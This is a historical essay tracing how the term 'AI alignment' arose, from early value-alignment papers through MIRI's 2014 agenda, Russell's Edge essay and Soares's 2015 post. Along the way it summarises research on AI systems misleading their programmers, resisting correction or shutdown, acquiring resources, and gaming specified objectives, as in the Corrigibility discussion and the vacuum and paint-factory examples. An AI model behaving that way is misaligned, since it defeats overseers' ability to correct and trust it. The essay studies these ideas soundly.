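Economics clearly influenced Shapiro and Shachter, since the first sentence of their abstract mentions the principal-agent problem. It is less clear whether they also took the word "alignment" from economists or managers. Both groups used the word, but Shapiro and Shachter may have chosen it on their own.

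In sociology, "Aligning actions" (Stokes and Hewitt, 1976) gives "alignment" two meanings, in a passage quoted by Language Log. In one sense, people align their actions with one another so that they can act together, as when two people carry a table. In the other, which mattered more to Stokes and Hewitt, people align their conduct with what a culture considers normal or desirable. A commenter on the blog found an earlier sociological use of the word in Erving Goffman's *Stigma* (1963), which has the heading "In-Group Alignments".

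Apologising for a broken vase can restore alignment in the cultural sense, but it would not make a robot that breaks vases aligned in the AI sense. There is also no sign that anyone in AI took the word from sociology. The blogger notes that the transcript of Yudkowsky's 2016 talk doesn't cite Stokes and Hewitt, found no reference to them in a quick scan of his other publications, and presumes that he treated the word as ordinary language. On this evidence, "Aligning actions" is a parallel use of the word, and showing that it influenced AI usage would take a citation or a recollection from someone involved.

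### Other AI papers from 2000 to 2013

No example of the exact phrase "AI alignment" has turned up in papers from these years on machine ethics, multi-agent systems or artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's). "Value alignment" has turned up only in the work of Shapiro and his co-authors. It appears in the March 2002 title and then in a 2003 section heading, "User-agent value alignment". In the 2003 paper, Shapiro and Gervasio also propose to turn the checking of an agent's behaviour into "a discourse about value alignment". That phrase needs no "with" after it, so it passes the test for the name of a problem, though apparently only one small group used it.

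Machine ethics had its own symposium at AAAI in 2005, where most of the work was based on logic. The phrase "AI alignment" may be missing from that work because researchers who want a machine to follow explicit ethical rules will naturally ask whether it obeys them, and have less reason to speak of aligning its values with a person's.

Multi-agent researchers described the problem in other terms. The call for AAAI's symposium "Collaborative Learning Agents", held at Stanford on the same three days as Shapiro and Shachter's, raised the question of how to get many programs "to address a pre-specified goal", such as winning a game of soccer, without tuning each one by hand. "Goal alignment" would be a natural name for this, but no early example of that phrase has turned up either. Multi-agent papers are a likely place to find one, because researchers in the field often have to give each program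 a private goal that serves a shared one.

People at the AGI conferences wrote about the ethical design of AI, or about machines that learn values. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) cites one such paper, Daniel Dewey's "Learning What to Value", from the 2011 conference. Dewey's title describes a task much like the one Shapiro and Gervasio had planned for their backseat driver, but doesn't use the word "alignment".

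Shapiro's 2001 doctoral thesis, *Value-Driven Agents*, is the text most likely to contain an earlier use. Shapiro and Gervasio credit the alignment proof to it, so the argument is older than the symposium paper, and the phrase "value alignment" may be too.

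## Mailing lists, forums and early AI safety writing before 2014

In 2001, the year of Shapiro's thesis, Yudkowsky was working on a similar problem but described it in different words. In the abstract of *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), he wonders whether an advanced AI's actions will be "benevolent or malevolent, safe or uncaring, helpful or hostile". The list doesn't include "aligned or misaligned", though that pair would have fitted easily.

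No text from before October 2014 has turned up in which Yudkowsky or his colleagues call an AI "aligned" with people or speak of its "alignment". This result is firm for two short papers from his circle, one from 2009 and one from 2013, which don't contain "align" in any form. It is much weaker for Yudkowsky's own long works, including *Creating Friendly AI*, the 2004 essay on humanity's extrapolated wishes and the 2008 chapter on AI and global risk, and weaker still for the mailing lists, where he wrote for years. Any of these could contain a passing "aligned", and only a word search of the full texts would rule it out.

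### The mailing lists and LessWrong

The Extropians list was an email group for people who hoped to use technology to go beyond human limits. In February 1999, Yudkowsky and Bostrom argued there about the goals of a superintelligent machine. Yudkowsky wrote in the thread *Posthuman mind control* (1999) that goals were "entirely unnecessary" to such a mind, and that it would largely ignore the ones it started with. Bostrom took the opposite view in the same thread, arguing that intelligent behaviour means purposeful action, so a machine that behaves intelligently has goals by definition.

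Anyone who talks of aligning a machine's goals with ours assumes that the machine has goals and will keep them. Bostrom's position in 1999 was compatible with that assumption, but Yudkowsky's was not. So if these archives contain Yudkowsky's first use of "aligned", it is more likely to date from after he changed his mind.

In April 2001, Yudkowsky sent the Extropians list a draft of "Friendly AI" for open commentary. He asked people to read its FAQ first, since he had already heard many of the questions. Version 1.0 followed on 15 June, with the subtitle "The Analysis and Design of Benevolent Goal Architectures".

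"Friendly" describes a machine's character, unlike "aligned", which describes its relation to something else. *What is Friendly AI?*, an introduction to the idea, helps to explain why a word for character suited it. The designers of a Friendly AI choose its nature from the start, so a well-designed one should have no hostility for safeguards to contain, and if it ever stops wanting to be Friendly, they have already failed.

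Other people adopted Yudkowsky's word even for their own designs. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel posted *Novamente goal system* (2002) to SL4, a mailing list about superhuman AI. The message described a goal called "MaximizeFriendliness" in his system Novamente. He thought this goal was very close to Yudkowsky's concept, and expected it to matter more once the system outpaced its human mentors. In an essay on AI morality, Goertzel also proposed a "value hierarchy" and considered which values would survive if a machine repeatedly rewrote itself to become more intelligent. Someone writing today might call that a problem of keeping each new version aligned with the last.

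Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, preferred the term "safe AI". His *SIAI critique*, which he posted to SL4 and a second list, attacks the Singularity Institute's guidelines for Friendly AI. A defender replied that the guidelines were about minds that derive their own values, and Hibbard answered that values can only be derived from other values. They disagreed about where a machine's values come from, which is close to the central question of later work on AI alignment.

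The discussion later moved to blogs. According to Timelines Wiki, the economist Robin Hanson started Overcoming Bias in November 2006, and Yudkowsky's posts there became the initial material for LessWrong. By November 2009, LessWrong's wiki had separate pages for Friendly and Unfriendly AI. On the talk page that now accompanies LessWrong's *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, someone suggested merging them, arguing that one concept was just the negation of the other. Vladimir Nesov, another contributor, complained that the article was too opaque to serve as an introduction.

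The people on that page abbreviated "Friendly AI" as "FAI" and "unfriendly AI" as "uFAI". Communities usually abbreviate a term only after they have settled on it, so "AI alignment" was almost certainly not LessWrong's usual term in 2009, though a single commenter may still have used it.

### Papers from Yudkowsky's institute

A participant in the 2020 LessWrong discussion said that MIRI, in its papers before the 2014 agenda, sometimes wrote offhandedly of AI being aligned with human values, as one wording among many, but gave no examples. Two such passages would make the claim credible, but none has turned up, and the institute's papers from those years contain many other wordings.

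In *Machine Ethics and Superintelligence* (2009), Carl Shulman, Henrik Jonsson and Nick Tarleton, who were visiting fellows at the institute, addressed researchers in machine ethics, the study of how to make artificial agents behave morally. These researchers mostly had in mind robots less capable than people. Shulman and colleagues picked out four assumptions that come with that picture:

- The robot cannot change its own design.
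- People will stay more powerful than the robot.
- Designers can test it in conditions much like those it will work in.
- Designers can improve it gradually, with plenty of chances to step in.

A superintelligent machine might violate all of these assumptions. The assumption about power is the clearest example. Owners can reward or punish a weak robot, which gives it a reason to cooperate even if it cares nothing for them. That reason disappears if a machine can impose its own preferences by force, so such a machine has to care about the right outcomes for their own sake. Shulman and colleagues concluded that designers should move away from fixed responses to particular situations and towards machines that choose between outcomes, with values that fully match humanity's. This is in nearly every respect the problem later called alignment, but the word does not appear in the paper.

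Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm, also of the institute, concentrated on how hard it is to say what people value. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012), they imagine a "Golem Genie" that will exactly enforce any moral theory we give it, throughout the universe and forever. If we tell it to maximise pleasure, it fills the universe with tiny minds that repeat a single pleasant experience. Muehlhauser and Helm then consider a machine with similar powers whose goal is to satisfy human desires. The easiest way to do this might be to rewire everyone to desire nothing except lying on the ground. The machine and the people would then agree, but only because the people had changed. "Aligned" has the same weakness as a description of success, because the word doesn't specify which side should change.

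In *Safety engineering for artificial general intelligence* (2014), Yampolskiy and Fox wanted AI systems to "provably" keep their good values even while improving themselves. The paper was probably written before 2014, because it lists Joshua Fox as an associate of the Singularity Institute, which had stopped using that name by 2013.

The clearest case is *Why We Need Friendly AI*, an article for general readers by Muehlhauser and Bostrom, who headed the field's two main organisations, MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute. It went online on 17 December 2013, less than a year before MIRI's drafts changed to "aligned AI". Muehlhauser and Bostrom warn that a machine with almost any final goal, even proving a theorem, would want the resources people depend on. They also argue against copying our present values into it. If the ancient Greeks had built such a machine with their own values,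 we would now think the result a tragedy, because the Greeks accepted slavery.

They list, as an open technical question, how an agent "with a desirable-to-humans utility function" could keep its goals as its picture of the world changes. "Desirable-to-humans" is an awkward adjective, and "aligned" would have meant the same thing. We would expect to see "aligned" here if either organisation had used it regularly, but it appears nowhere in the article.

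The participant may still be right, because the institute published other papers in these years. Someone from MIRI also recalled in the same discussion that its researchers had used phrases like "reliably aligned with the intentions of its programmers" before November 2014, but didn't say how long before or in which document.

### Other writers on AI risk

Outside the institute, the vocabulary was just as varied. The roboticist Hans Moravec thought of intelligent machines as children of our minds and expected them to take on human values as they grew up with us. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro was less hopeful. Burden summarises Omohundro's 2008 work as arguing that nearly any goal gives a machine reasons to preserve itself, gather resources and resist changes to the goal. Omohundro called these tendencies "drives".

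Stuart Armstrong's *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* discusses the claim that high intelligence does not bring good motives with it. Armstrong, who worked with Bostrom at Oxford, wrote of an agent's "final goals" because words like "ethics" made machines sound too human. Bostrom named the claim the "orthogonality thesis". "Orthogonality" and "alignment" are both metaphors from geometry, but there is no sign that one led to the other. Orthogonality is a relation between an agent's intelligence and its goals, while alignment is a relation between its goals and ours.

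Russell's earlier wording is more surprising, because he is now closely associated with "value alignment". The 2010 edition of his textbook with Norvig, as quoted in an archived copy of Wikipedia's *Friendly artificial intelligence*, discusses Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter. It describes the challenge as one of "mechanism design", an economics term for setting up rules under which agents with their own aims produce a good result, and uses Yudkowsky's adjective, "friendly", for the machine's goals.

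The table gives the words these writers used at points where someone today might well write "aligned".

| Writer | Date | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, as Timelines Wiki quotes him | 1998 | "share our goals and values" |
| Shulman and colleagues | 2009 | "prefer the same outcomes as humanity" |
| Russell and Norvig, as Wikipedia quotes them | 2010 | "utility functions that will remain friendly" |
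| Muehlhauser and Helm | 2012 | "want what we want" |
| Yampolskiy and Fox | By 2014, probably earlier | "human-friendly values" |
| Muehlhauser and Bostrom | December 2013 | "share our values" |

These phrases mostly use everyday verbs such as "share" and "want". Someone who writes that way could also have written "aligned with our values" once or twice without noticing, so the participant's claim is plausible even without an example.

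*Superintelligence*, published in July 2014, is the most important book of the period and needs its own word search, as does Omohundro's 2008 paper. Burden's chapter cannot replace those searches because it is a 2023 history that applies "the alignment problem" to ideas from as far back as the 1960s. Its use of the phrase when discussing Bostrom or Omohundro is therefore not evidence that either of them used it. Finding "aligned" in *Superintelligence* would give a secure date three months before October 2014, but it would not show that Bostrom called the problem "alignment", since his name for it was "the control problem".

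### "Aligned" under an earlier date

Three passages look like early uses, but the wording of each may be later than it seems. The strongest is in the archived Wikipedia article, which credits Bostrom with the view that AI systems are dangerous unless their goals are identical to human ethics or "very closely aligned" with them. The article then quotes Bostrom, who uses the phrase "human friendly", so "aligned" is a Wikipedia editor's paraphrase, used in passing as an adjective.

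The archived copy dates from 17 September 2014 at the earliest, and possibly from October or later, although its address suggests January 2013. One of its footnotes gives 17 September 2014 as the day an editor consulted a *Guardian* article. The sentence about Bostrom could be older than the copy, and the Wikipedia article's page history should show when somebody added it. If it was there in 2012, for instance, an anonymous editor wrote of AI "aligned" with human ethics before any known use by Yudkowsky.

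A more misleading case is an online bibliography that lists Wikipedia's *Friendly artificial intelligence* (2003) with the exact date 28 October 2003. Its summary contains the phrase "at least align with human interests", which looks like an early use. But the opening of the archived copy from 2014 or later doesn't contain that phrase, and describes a friendly AI's effect on humanity only as "positive rather than negative". The bibliography most likely pairs the date when the article began with a much more recent version of its text.

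The passage with the earliest date is from 1979, 23 years before Shapiro and Shachter's paper. According to Timelines Wiki, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin described the challenge of "aligning the goals" of machines with those of humans in Pamela McCorduck's book *Machines Who Think*. However, this is the timeline's summary and not a quotation, so the wording may not be Fredkin's. The same timeline uses "lack of goal alignment" when discussing fiction from before 1950, where the phrase is clearly its own. Checking McCorduck's book would settle what Fredkin said. Even if he did say "aligning", it would be an early use of the verb and not of "AI alignment".

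### The moral alignment of role-playing games

The *Dungeons & Dragons* sense of "alignment" was already familiar when Yudkowsky began writing about AI. In the game, a character's alignment combines two scales, lawful to chaotic and good to evil. Language Log quotes examples in which a tyrant can be lawful and evil, while Robin Hood is chaotic but good.

A *Dungeons & Dragons* player could naturally apply these labels to a machine in a story. If a robot carried out every order of a cruel king, the player might call it lawful evil, while an AI researcher might call it perfectly aligned with the king. The game's "alignment" describes the robot's character rather than its relation to someone else, so in this respect it is closer to Yudkowsky's old word "Friendly" than to the "aligned" that replaced it.

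Nothing found so far connects *Dungeons & Dragons* to the technical term "alignment". The Language Log blogger suspected that the game had helped to spread the word "alignment", but gave no evidence that AI researchers took it from there. The reader who credited Yudkowsky's circle didn't mention games. The game may have had an influence, since many people who write about AI have probably played it or games based on it. To establish that, we would need somebody at MIRI, or Russell, to say they had the game in mind when they chose the word.

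## The documents of October to December 2014

On 18 October 2014, MIRI released "Corrigibility", a paper by Yudkowsky, Soares, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom's colleague at Oxford. MIRI's release note, *New paper*, described the subject as "a new problem area in Friendly AI research" and called the paper's three MIRI authors the "Friendly AI research team". On 23 December, MIRI published a research agenda whose title began with "Aligning". Between the two releases, MIRI changed what it called the problem, and Russell published an essay that called it "the value alignment problem".

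### "Corrigibility" and the agenda drafts

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) look for a way to build a capable AI that lets its makers correct it or switch it off, even though almost any goal gives it a reason to resist. They try several ways to reward an agent for obeying a shutdown button without giving it a reason to press the button itself or keep people away from it, but none fully works.

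The text uses "aligned" twice and never uses "alignment". The first use is in an argument against adding a penalty for deception when programmers worry that they have given a machine the wrong goal. The machine would still do better by its own goal if the programmers believed the goal was right, so it has a reason to look for ways of misleading them that the written definition of "deception" doesn't cover. Soares and colleagues argue that if the machine would run such a search at all, even one that finds nothing, then "the system's interests aren't aligned with the programmers'". They compare adding the penalty to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster because it burns the bread.

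The second "aligned" comes a little later, in a description of an ideal machine that somehow understands that it may have flaws and is "in a deep sense aligned with its programmers' motivations". Soares and colleagues admit that they are not close to expressing this mathematically.

In both places "aligned" is an ordinary adjective that needs "with" after it. "Corrigibility" doesn't define "aligned", but it gives a four-part definition of "corrigible", a word that Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, had suggested in a Facebook discussion in May 2014. The paper's new term was "corrigible", which counts against a 2025 claim that the paper introduced "AI alignment".

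These quotations come from the version for a workshop in Austin on 25 and 26 January 2015. MIRI's release note reproduces the October abstract, which matches the workshop abstract word for word and contains no form of "align", but the rest of the paper could have changed by January. The two uses are therefore confirmed for January 2015 and only probable for October. If the October text did contain them, it is the earliest known document with Yudkowsky's name on it that uses "aligned" in this sense. The paper has four authors, and we can't tell which of them chose the word.

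MIRI was also drafting its agenda that autumn. Rob Bensinger, who works at MIRI, later checked the drafts and reported that they used "Friendly AI" on 23 October and "aligned AI" by 20 November, and that looser phrases with "aligned" were in use earlier. The drafts seem to be unpublished, so his report is not an attestation, but its specific dates make it better evidence than unaided memory.

"Aligned AI" also drops the "with" that follows "aligned" in "Corrigibility", so the reader has to know already what the AI is aligned with. It takes the same place in a sentence as "Friendly AI", which would have made it easy to replace the older term.

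### Russell's essay on Edge

On 14 November, Edge published *The Myth Of AI* (Lanier, 2014), a talk by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier. He compared the fear of a machine takeover to religious superstition. He thought this fear distracted people from harms that were already happening, such as the falling incomes of human translators, who aren't paid when translation programs use their work. John Brockman, who ran the site, invited comments of up to 500 words. Edge lists eighteen people who responded, with Russell second to last.

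In *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014), which MIRI published online on 18 November, Muehlhauser complained that some participants had misunderstood the usual case for AI as an existential risk, and guessed that they hadn't had time to read *Superintelligence*.

Russell (2014) took the risk seriously in *Of myths and moonshine*. The essay's exact date is uncertain. One online bibliography gives 14 November, but that is the date of Lanier's talk, and the bibliography's AI-generated abstract mostly summarises Lanier's argument under Russell's name. Russell must have finished the essay after other comments had appeared, because he answers them. A LessWrong reader regretted that it had appeared "much later than the others". It was online by the end of November, because another LessWrong commenter mentioned it and described Lanier's piece as "from earlier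 this month".

Russell opens with the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who on 11 September 1933 dismissed the hope of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine". The next day, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had suggested in the Edge discussion that such gaps last centuries, and Russell points out that this one lasted hours. He doesn't claim that this proves anything about AI, but he thinks a convincing argument for a more than infinitesimal chance of disaster is enough to justify concern. He rejects bad arguments, such as claims that a computer will spontaneously become conscious and evil, and complains that other contributors answered only those and ignored the better ones from Omohundro and Bostrom.

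Russell's own argument assumes only a machine that makes good decisions, meaning ones with a high expected score on a utility function, which a human designer has presumably written. He sees two problems. The function may not be "perfectly aligned" with humanity's values, which are hard to pin down. Any sufficiently capable system will also act to preserve itself and gain resources, because both help it do its job.

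He adds a point about optimisation. If a system optimises over *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often push the others to extreme values. An invented example shows why. Suppose that a program runs a paint factory, and its objective is daily output. It also decides how many tonnes of waste, *w*, to pour into the river, anywhere from 0 to 50, and each tonne saves enough time to make two more tins of paint:

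output = 100 + 2*w*

The program sets *w* to 50 and makes 200 tins. Now suppose that a tin is worth 1 to us and each tonne of waste does 3 worth of damage downstream. The true value of a day's work is

(100 + 2*w*) − 3*w* = 100 − *w*

which is highest when *w* is 0. The program has chosen the worst of all the options, and making it a better optimiser would not help. Russell's "often" is important, because if the waste made no difference to output, the program would have no reason to pour out more of it. The trouble comes when something we care about can be traded for something the objective counts. Russell compares this to the story of King Midas, who also got exactly what he asked for. He adds that a very capable machine on the internet could do irreversible harm.

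Russell proposes to change the field's aim. AI researchers had always tried to improve decisions whatever the utility function was, but he wants them to build intelligence that is "provably aligned with human values". He does not call for regulation of basic research, which he considers infeasible and misdirected. He then writes that, for practical reasons, people will have to solve "the value alignment problem even for relatively unintelligent AI systems" that work around humans. He doesn't give those reasons, but a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase to reach the dust behind it would be a small case of the problem. He ends hopefully by comparing AI to nuclear fusion, where containment is a normal part of the research.

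His wording becomes more like a name as the essay goes on. He twice uses "aligned" as an adjective followed by "with", and only then writes "the value alignment problem", which stands alone. This last phrase passes the test for a field name. But his earlier wording had prepared readers for it, so someone who had never seen the phrase could work out what it meant. We therefore can't infer that the name was already in use.

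This essay doesn't contain the well-known sentence about a system that must "align its values" with those of the people around it. *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* dates that sentence to 2014, but the sentence opens the abstract of *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, so it is probably from 2016.

Organisations that worked on AI risk welcomed the essay. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) quoted much of it, including the sentence with "the value alignment problem", and told readers that Russell "describes FHI's position". FHI was claiming the ideas, but not the wording. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, where Russell was an external adviser, announced the essay on 8 December. Its headline, *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014), still used the older vocabulary of risk.

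### "AI value alignment problem"

A LessWrong post, *Stuart Russell* (2014), also reproduced Russell's essay. After Russell's name, its title continues "AI value alignment problem must be an 'intrinsic part'" of the field's mainstream agenda. Russell had written "value alignment problem" and "intrinsic part", but whoever wrote the title added "AI" before the first phrase, perhaps only so that readers would know the subject.

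*Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a later LessWrong post about Russell's textbook, lists the post under 2014, so the year is certain. The poster describes Russell's comment as "at the very bottom" of the Edge page, but the designer Kai Krause's name now follows Russell's in the list of contributors. The post therefore probably went up before Krause's comment, most likely in late November.

This title is the closest match to "AI alignment" found so far in a text from 2014. The extra word in "AI value alignment" limits the phrase to an AI's values, while "AI alignment" can cover more.

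A commenter proposed, as "just a branding suggestion", that MIRI present its work to companies and universities as the "AI value alignment problem / AI goal alignment problem". The commenter gave the example of a firm whose stock-trading program keeps rewriting itself to beat a rival's. The firm would want proof that the program would still try to make a profit for it after changing beyond recognition. Because MIRI was studying how to keep an AI's goals fixed through such changes, the commenter thought it could establish a subfield "unrelated to the whole 'fate of humanity'-thing" and persuade people of the larger worry later.

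This comment is the earliest text found in which someone considers "alignment" as a name for the field and gives a reason for preferring it. The commenter liked the phrase because it left out human extinction, which is surprising given the later history. The "goal alignment" in the example also differs slightly from Russell's. It requires each new version of the program to keep the old version's goal, and the firm's goal could be bad for everyone else.

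There is no sign that MIRI acted on the suggestion. Its drafts used "aligned AI" by 20 November, probably before the comment, and the December agenda had "superintelligence" in its title, which did not avoid the subject of humanity's fate.

Other readers objected to the word "provably". One argued that human beings are not provably aligned with one another, and that nothing could be proved about "human beings" because the term has no mathematical definition. The same reader added that if people's values differ, an AI can't be aligned with all of them. Someone replied that an AI could optimise for a combination of everyone's values and so "align reasonably well with all of them", unless those values conflicted dramatically. The two were arguing about whose values count, a question Russell's essay leaves open. Both used his word "aligned" without asking what it meant, which suggests that they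 found it easy to understand.

### The agenda of 23 December

In *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) use "aligned with human interests", or simply "aligned", to describe "a smarter-than-human system that reliably pursues beneficial goals".

They divide the work of building such a system into three challenges:

- **Making it reliable.** In a 2002 experiment, an evolutionary algorithm had the task of designing an oscillator. It used the tracks on a circuit board as a radio and picked up signals from nearby computers. It would not have found this trick in a simulation that left out the tracks, and a much cleverer system could surprise its makers far more.
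- **Making it correctable.** The first version will contain mistakes, so the system has to help its programmers fix them. This is the subject of "Corrigibility".
- **Giving it good goals.** A system with the goal of curing cancer might kidnap people for its experiments. Since nobody can write down everything that "cure cancer" leaves unsaid, the system has to learn what people value. Even that can go wrong. If its examples of good outcomes are all scenes of happy humans, it may conclude that people want mechanical dolls that imitate happiness.

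On this definition, an AI with perfect values could still fail to be aligned, because it might pursue them unreliably. But Soares and Fallenstein don't always keep to it. When they discuss values, they write that reliable and error-tolerant designs "are only beneficial if they are aligned with human interests". Since a reliable system may still lack alignment in this sense, the word must mean having the right goals. In the section on decision theory, they warn that a system could reason badly and do harm "even if otherwise aligned with human interests", which again separates alignment from reliability. MIRI's agenda therefore contained both senses from the start, a narrow one close to Russell's and a wide one close to the definition on Yudkowsky's Arbital page.

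Soares and Fallenstein want a theory that explains why a system can be trusted, not just a system that seems to meet the three challenges. They use chess as an example. In 1836, Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play chess, because the position on the board doesn't determine the next move. In 1950, Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the whole tree of possible moves. No computer can do this, but programmers who know what the ideal is can design good approximations to it.

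A LessWrong reader doubted that such a theory was possible for minds like ours. People's goals drift as they learn, and the reader thought this drift made human intelligence so general. If so, a humanlike AI that "reliably" pursued fixed goals would be a contradiction. Soares answered that a mind could keep learning new ways to solve problems and still be reliable in the sense he meant. They didn't settle the objection, which is a basic one because "reliably" is half of the definition.

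Soares's replies in that discussion also show that the new vocabulary was recent. Although he had just published a document that defined "aligned", he used the old abbreviation for Friendly AI when he described the state of "FAI research" to another reader, who doubted that a useful theory of safety could come before advanced machine intelligence.

Soares and Fallenstein's agenda doesn't contain the later term "AI alignment", at least in the copy that is easiest to find. They write "superintelligence alignment" five times and use "alignment" in two other places. They call for "the study of superintelligence alignment" to begin as soon as possible, plainly using the phrase as the name of a research area.

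That copy is a light revision of the December text. It cites reports from 2015, and it calls a solid theoretical understanding "important", where the December text, as quoted in MIRI's announcement of 23 December, has "necessary". The announcement also quotes the definition of "aligned", so that was in the December text. The five uses of "superintelligence alignment" very probably were too, since LessWrong readers quoted other sentences from the same pages soon after the release, and those sentences match the revised copy. The archived copy from 3 January 2015 could confirm this.

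MIRI's later web page for the agenda contains the phrase "AI alignment research". The page lists *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, the title MIRI adopted in 2016, beside the year 2014. Because the page was written later, its wording is not evidence of how MIRI wrote in 2014.

### Who borrowed from whom

| Date | Author | Exact wording | Type of use |
|---|---|---|---|
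| 18 October 2014 | MIRI, release note | "Friendly AI research" | Older field name |
| 18 October 2014, if the text is unchanged; January 2015 at the latest | Soares and colleagues | "aligned with its programmers' motivations" | Passing adjective |
| 23 October 2014 | MIRI drafts, according to Bensinger | "Friendly AI" | Older field name |
| By 20 November 2014 | MIRI drafts, according to Bensinger | "aligned AI" | Adjective in place of "Friendly" |
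| 14 to 30 November 2014 | Russell | "the value alignment problem" | Name of a problem |
| Probably late November 2014 | LessWrong post | "AI value alignment problem" | Name of a problem, with "AI" added |
| Soon after the post | LessWrong commenter | "AI goal alignment problem" | Proposed name |
| 23 December 2014 | Soares and Fallenstein | "aligned with human interests" | Adjective with a definition |
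| Very probably 23 December 2014 | Soares and Fallenstein | "superintelligence alignment" | Name of a research area |

Russell was the first of these writers to publish the noun "alignment". His essay came out at least three weeks before the agenda, and no MIRI text from before the essay is known to contain the word. The adjective "aligned" probably appeared at MIRI first, in "Corrigibility", but it is such an ordinary word that this means little.

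MIRI was following the Edge discussion closely and had more than three weeks to add a phrase to the agenda, so it could have taken the noun from Russell's essay. However, the agenda doesn't cite the essay. The "Russell (2014)" in its references is a paper about logic and probability. The essay is less likely to have caused the earlier change from "Friendly AI" to "aligned AI". That change came between 23 October and 20 November, and the essay cannot have appeared before 14 November, when 22 of those 28 days had passed. If the essay was as late as the LessWrong reader's complaint suggests, it may have come out after the change.

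It is also possible that Russell borrowed the word from MIRI. He knew the institute's arguments, and his textbook had discussed Yudkowsky's work years before. When a LessWrong reader asked whether Russell had been in touch with MIRI, someone answered, "He has." But the essay names Omohundro and Bostrom for their arguments and doesn't credit anyone for the word.

MIRI and Russell were in contact, so either could have picked up the word from the other in conversation, and the publication dates would then tell us very little. A MIRI employee remembers Russell suggesting the term privately in 2014. This would explain how MIRI's drafts could change before his essay was out, but none of the documents in the table mentions such a conversation. MIRI's second research agenda (Taylor et al., 2016) cites Russell's 2014 essay for its two problems, the imperfect utility function and the drive for resources.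 This credits him with the argument but leaves open where MIRI got the name.

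## From January 2015 to Yudkowsky's 2016 talk

At the start of 2015, MIRI's new agenda contained the phrase "superintelligence alignment" but not "AI alignment". By the end of May, MIRI's incoming director was using "AI alignment" in public without explaining it. In the months between, most people who wrote about the problem still used a verb or an adjective instead of the noun "alignment".

### The open letter's research priorities

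In January 2015, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a Boston organisation concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, held a conference in Puerto Rico that brought together groups worried about AI and leading AI researchers. An open letter followed, calling for research to keep AI "robust and beneficial". Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) drafted the accompanying list of research topics, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence*, in a version dated 23 January.

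Russell, Dewey and Tegmark sort the work under four headings. Verification means proving that a system meets its formal requirements, and validity means making sure those requirements are the right ones. They illustrate the difference with a robot vacuum cleaner required to clean up as much dirt as possible. It can meet this requirement perfectly by emptying its container onto the floor and cleaning up the same dirt repeatedly. Security means protecting a system against outsiders, and control means people's ability to correct it once it is running.

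Under long-term validity, the list covers what Russell had called "the value alignment problem" two months earlier. According to the list, it may be impossible to write down human preferences for a machine that acts across many domains, which makes "aligning" its values with ours difficult. Its example is a utility function that covers an entire body of law. Even a literal version would work badly, because people write laws expecting somebody to interpret them case by case.

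The quotation marks around "aligning" are in the original. They suggest that the drafters thought the word was new to their readers, or a little imprecise. The list also ends with the hope that AI will stay beneficial "and aligned with human interests", a phrase from MIRI's December agenda, which the list cites. But the noun "alignment" does not appear in the list's main text, although Russell is the first of the three named drafters. Many other people commented on the draft, so the choice of words may not have been his.

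FLI also produced a longer list, *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, which repeats the sentence about "aligning", including the quotation marks. Elsewhere it refers to goals that designers have "successfully loaded into an AI" and describes a "friendly AI" vision in which those goals stay fixed while the machine improves itself. Its writers evidently had no settled name for the subject.

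### MIRI's blog from January to May

MIRI's wording was nearly as mixed. The abstract of Soares's "The Value Learning Problem", released in January, contains no form of "align" and describes the difficulty as a poor "fit between human intentions and formal specification". The abstract of another report in the same series, on how a machine could trust a smarter version of itself, contains the phrase "aligned with human interests".

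The noun "alignment" appears in an annotated bibliography that MIRI released soon after its February newsletter. The announcement divides recent research into six topics and adds that these are not the only ones relevant to "the study of alignment". Here the word names a subject without "AI" before it, which would have been redundant because the announcement opens by asking how people could align superintelligent systems with the interests of humanity. *MIRI's New Technical Research Agenda* (2015), a guest post for FLI on 18 March, returns to the adjective, referring to systems that are "reliably aligned with human interests". The page lists Soares as the author, but the introduction credits Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director.

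The earliest securely dated text found so far with the exact words "AI alignment" is the post in which Soares introduced himself as Muehlhauser's successor. It is now on MIRI's blog, on the same page as a later announcement, *Grants and fundraisers*. Soares writes that he will take over "on Monday morning". The June newsletter gives his starting date as 1 June 2015, which was a Monday, and points readers to his introduction. Muehlhauser had announced his departure on 6 May, so Soares wrote the post between then and 31 May, most likely in the last few days of May.

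Soares uses the phrase "AI alignment" three times. He writes that MIRI's research guide is for students who want to get involved with "AI alignment research", that a series of summer workshops deals with "various technical AI alignment problems", and that a summer programme will teach the skills people need for research "in the field of AI alignment". None of the three needs a "with" after "alignment", and in the last he explicitly calls AI alignment a field.

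If MIRI had edited the post later, the change would be easy to detect by comparing the post with two copies. Soares posted one on LessWrong under the title *Taking the reins at MIRI*, and *Upcoming AMA with new MIRI Executive Director Nate Soares*, an announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes the other.

Soares doesn't define the phrase, although he was writing for supporters as well as researchers. Writers usually explain a name they have just invented, so people at MIRI were likely already saying "AI alignment" to one another, and an earlier written use may well exist. The best places to look are the research guide itself, which Soares had put together before he wrote the post, and MIRI's posts from the three months after the bibliography.

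The new name had not replaced the old ones. In *I am Nate Soares AMA*, a question session on the Effective Altruism Forum on 11 June, Soares introduced MIRI's subject as "technical problems of long-term AI safety". Someone asked which parts of reducing existential risk were most neglected, and he named policy and international coordination. He said that working out how to build "an aligned AI" was only part of the problem, because somebody also has to make sure that the AI that gets built is an aligned one, which is much harder during an arms race. He used "aligned" here to describe the AI itself, separately from the politics of who builds it.

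### The Future of Life Institute's grants

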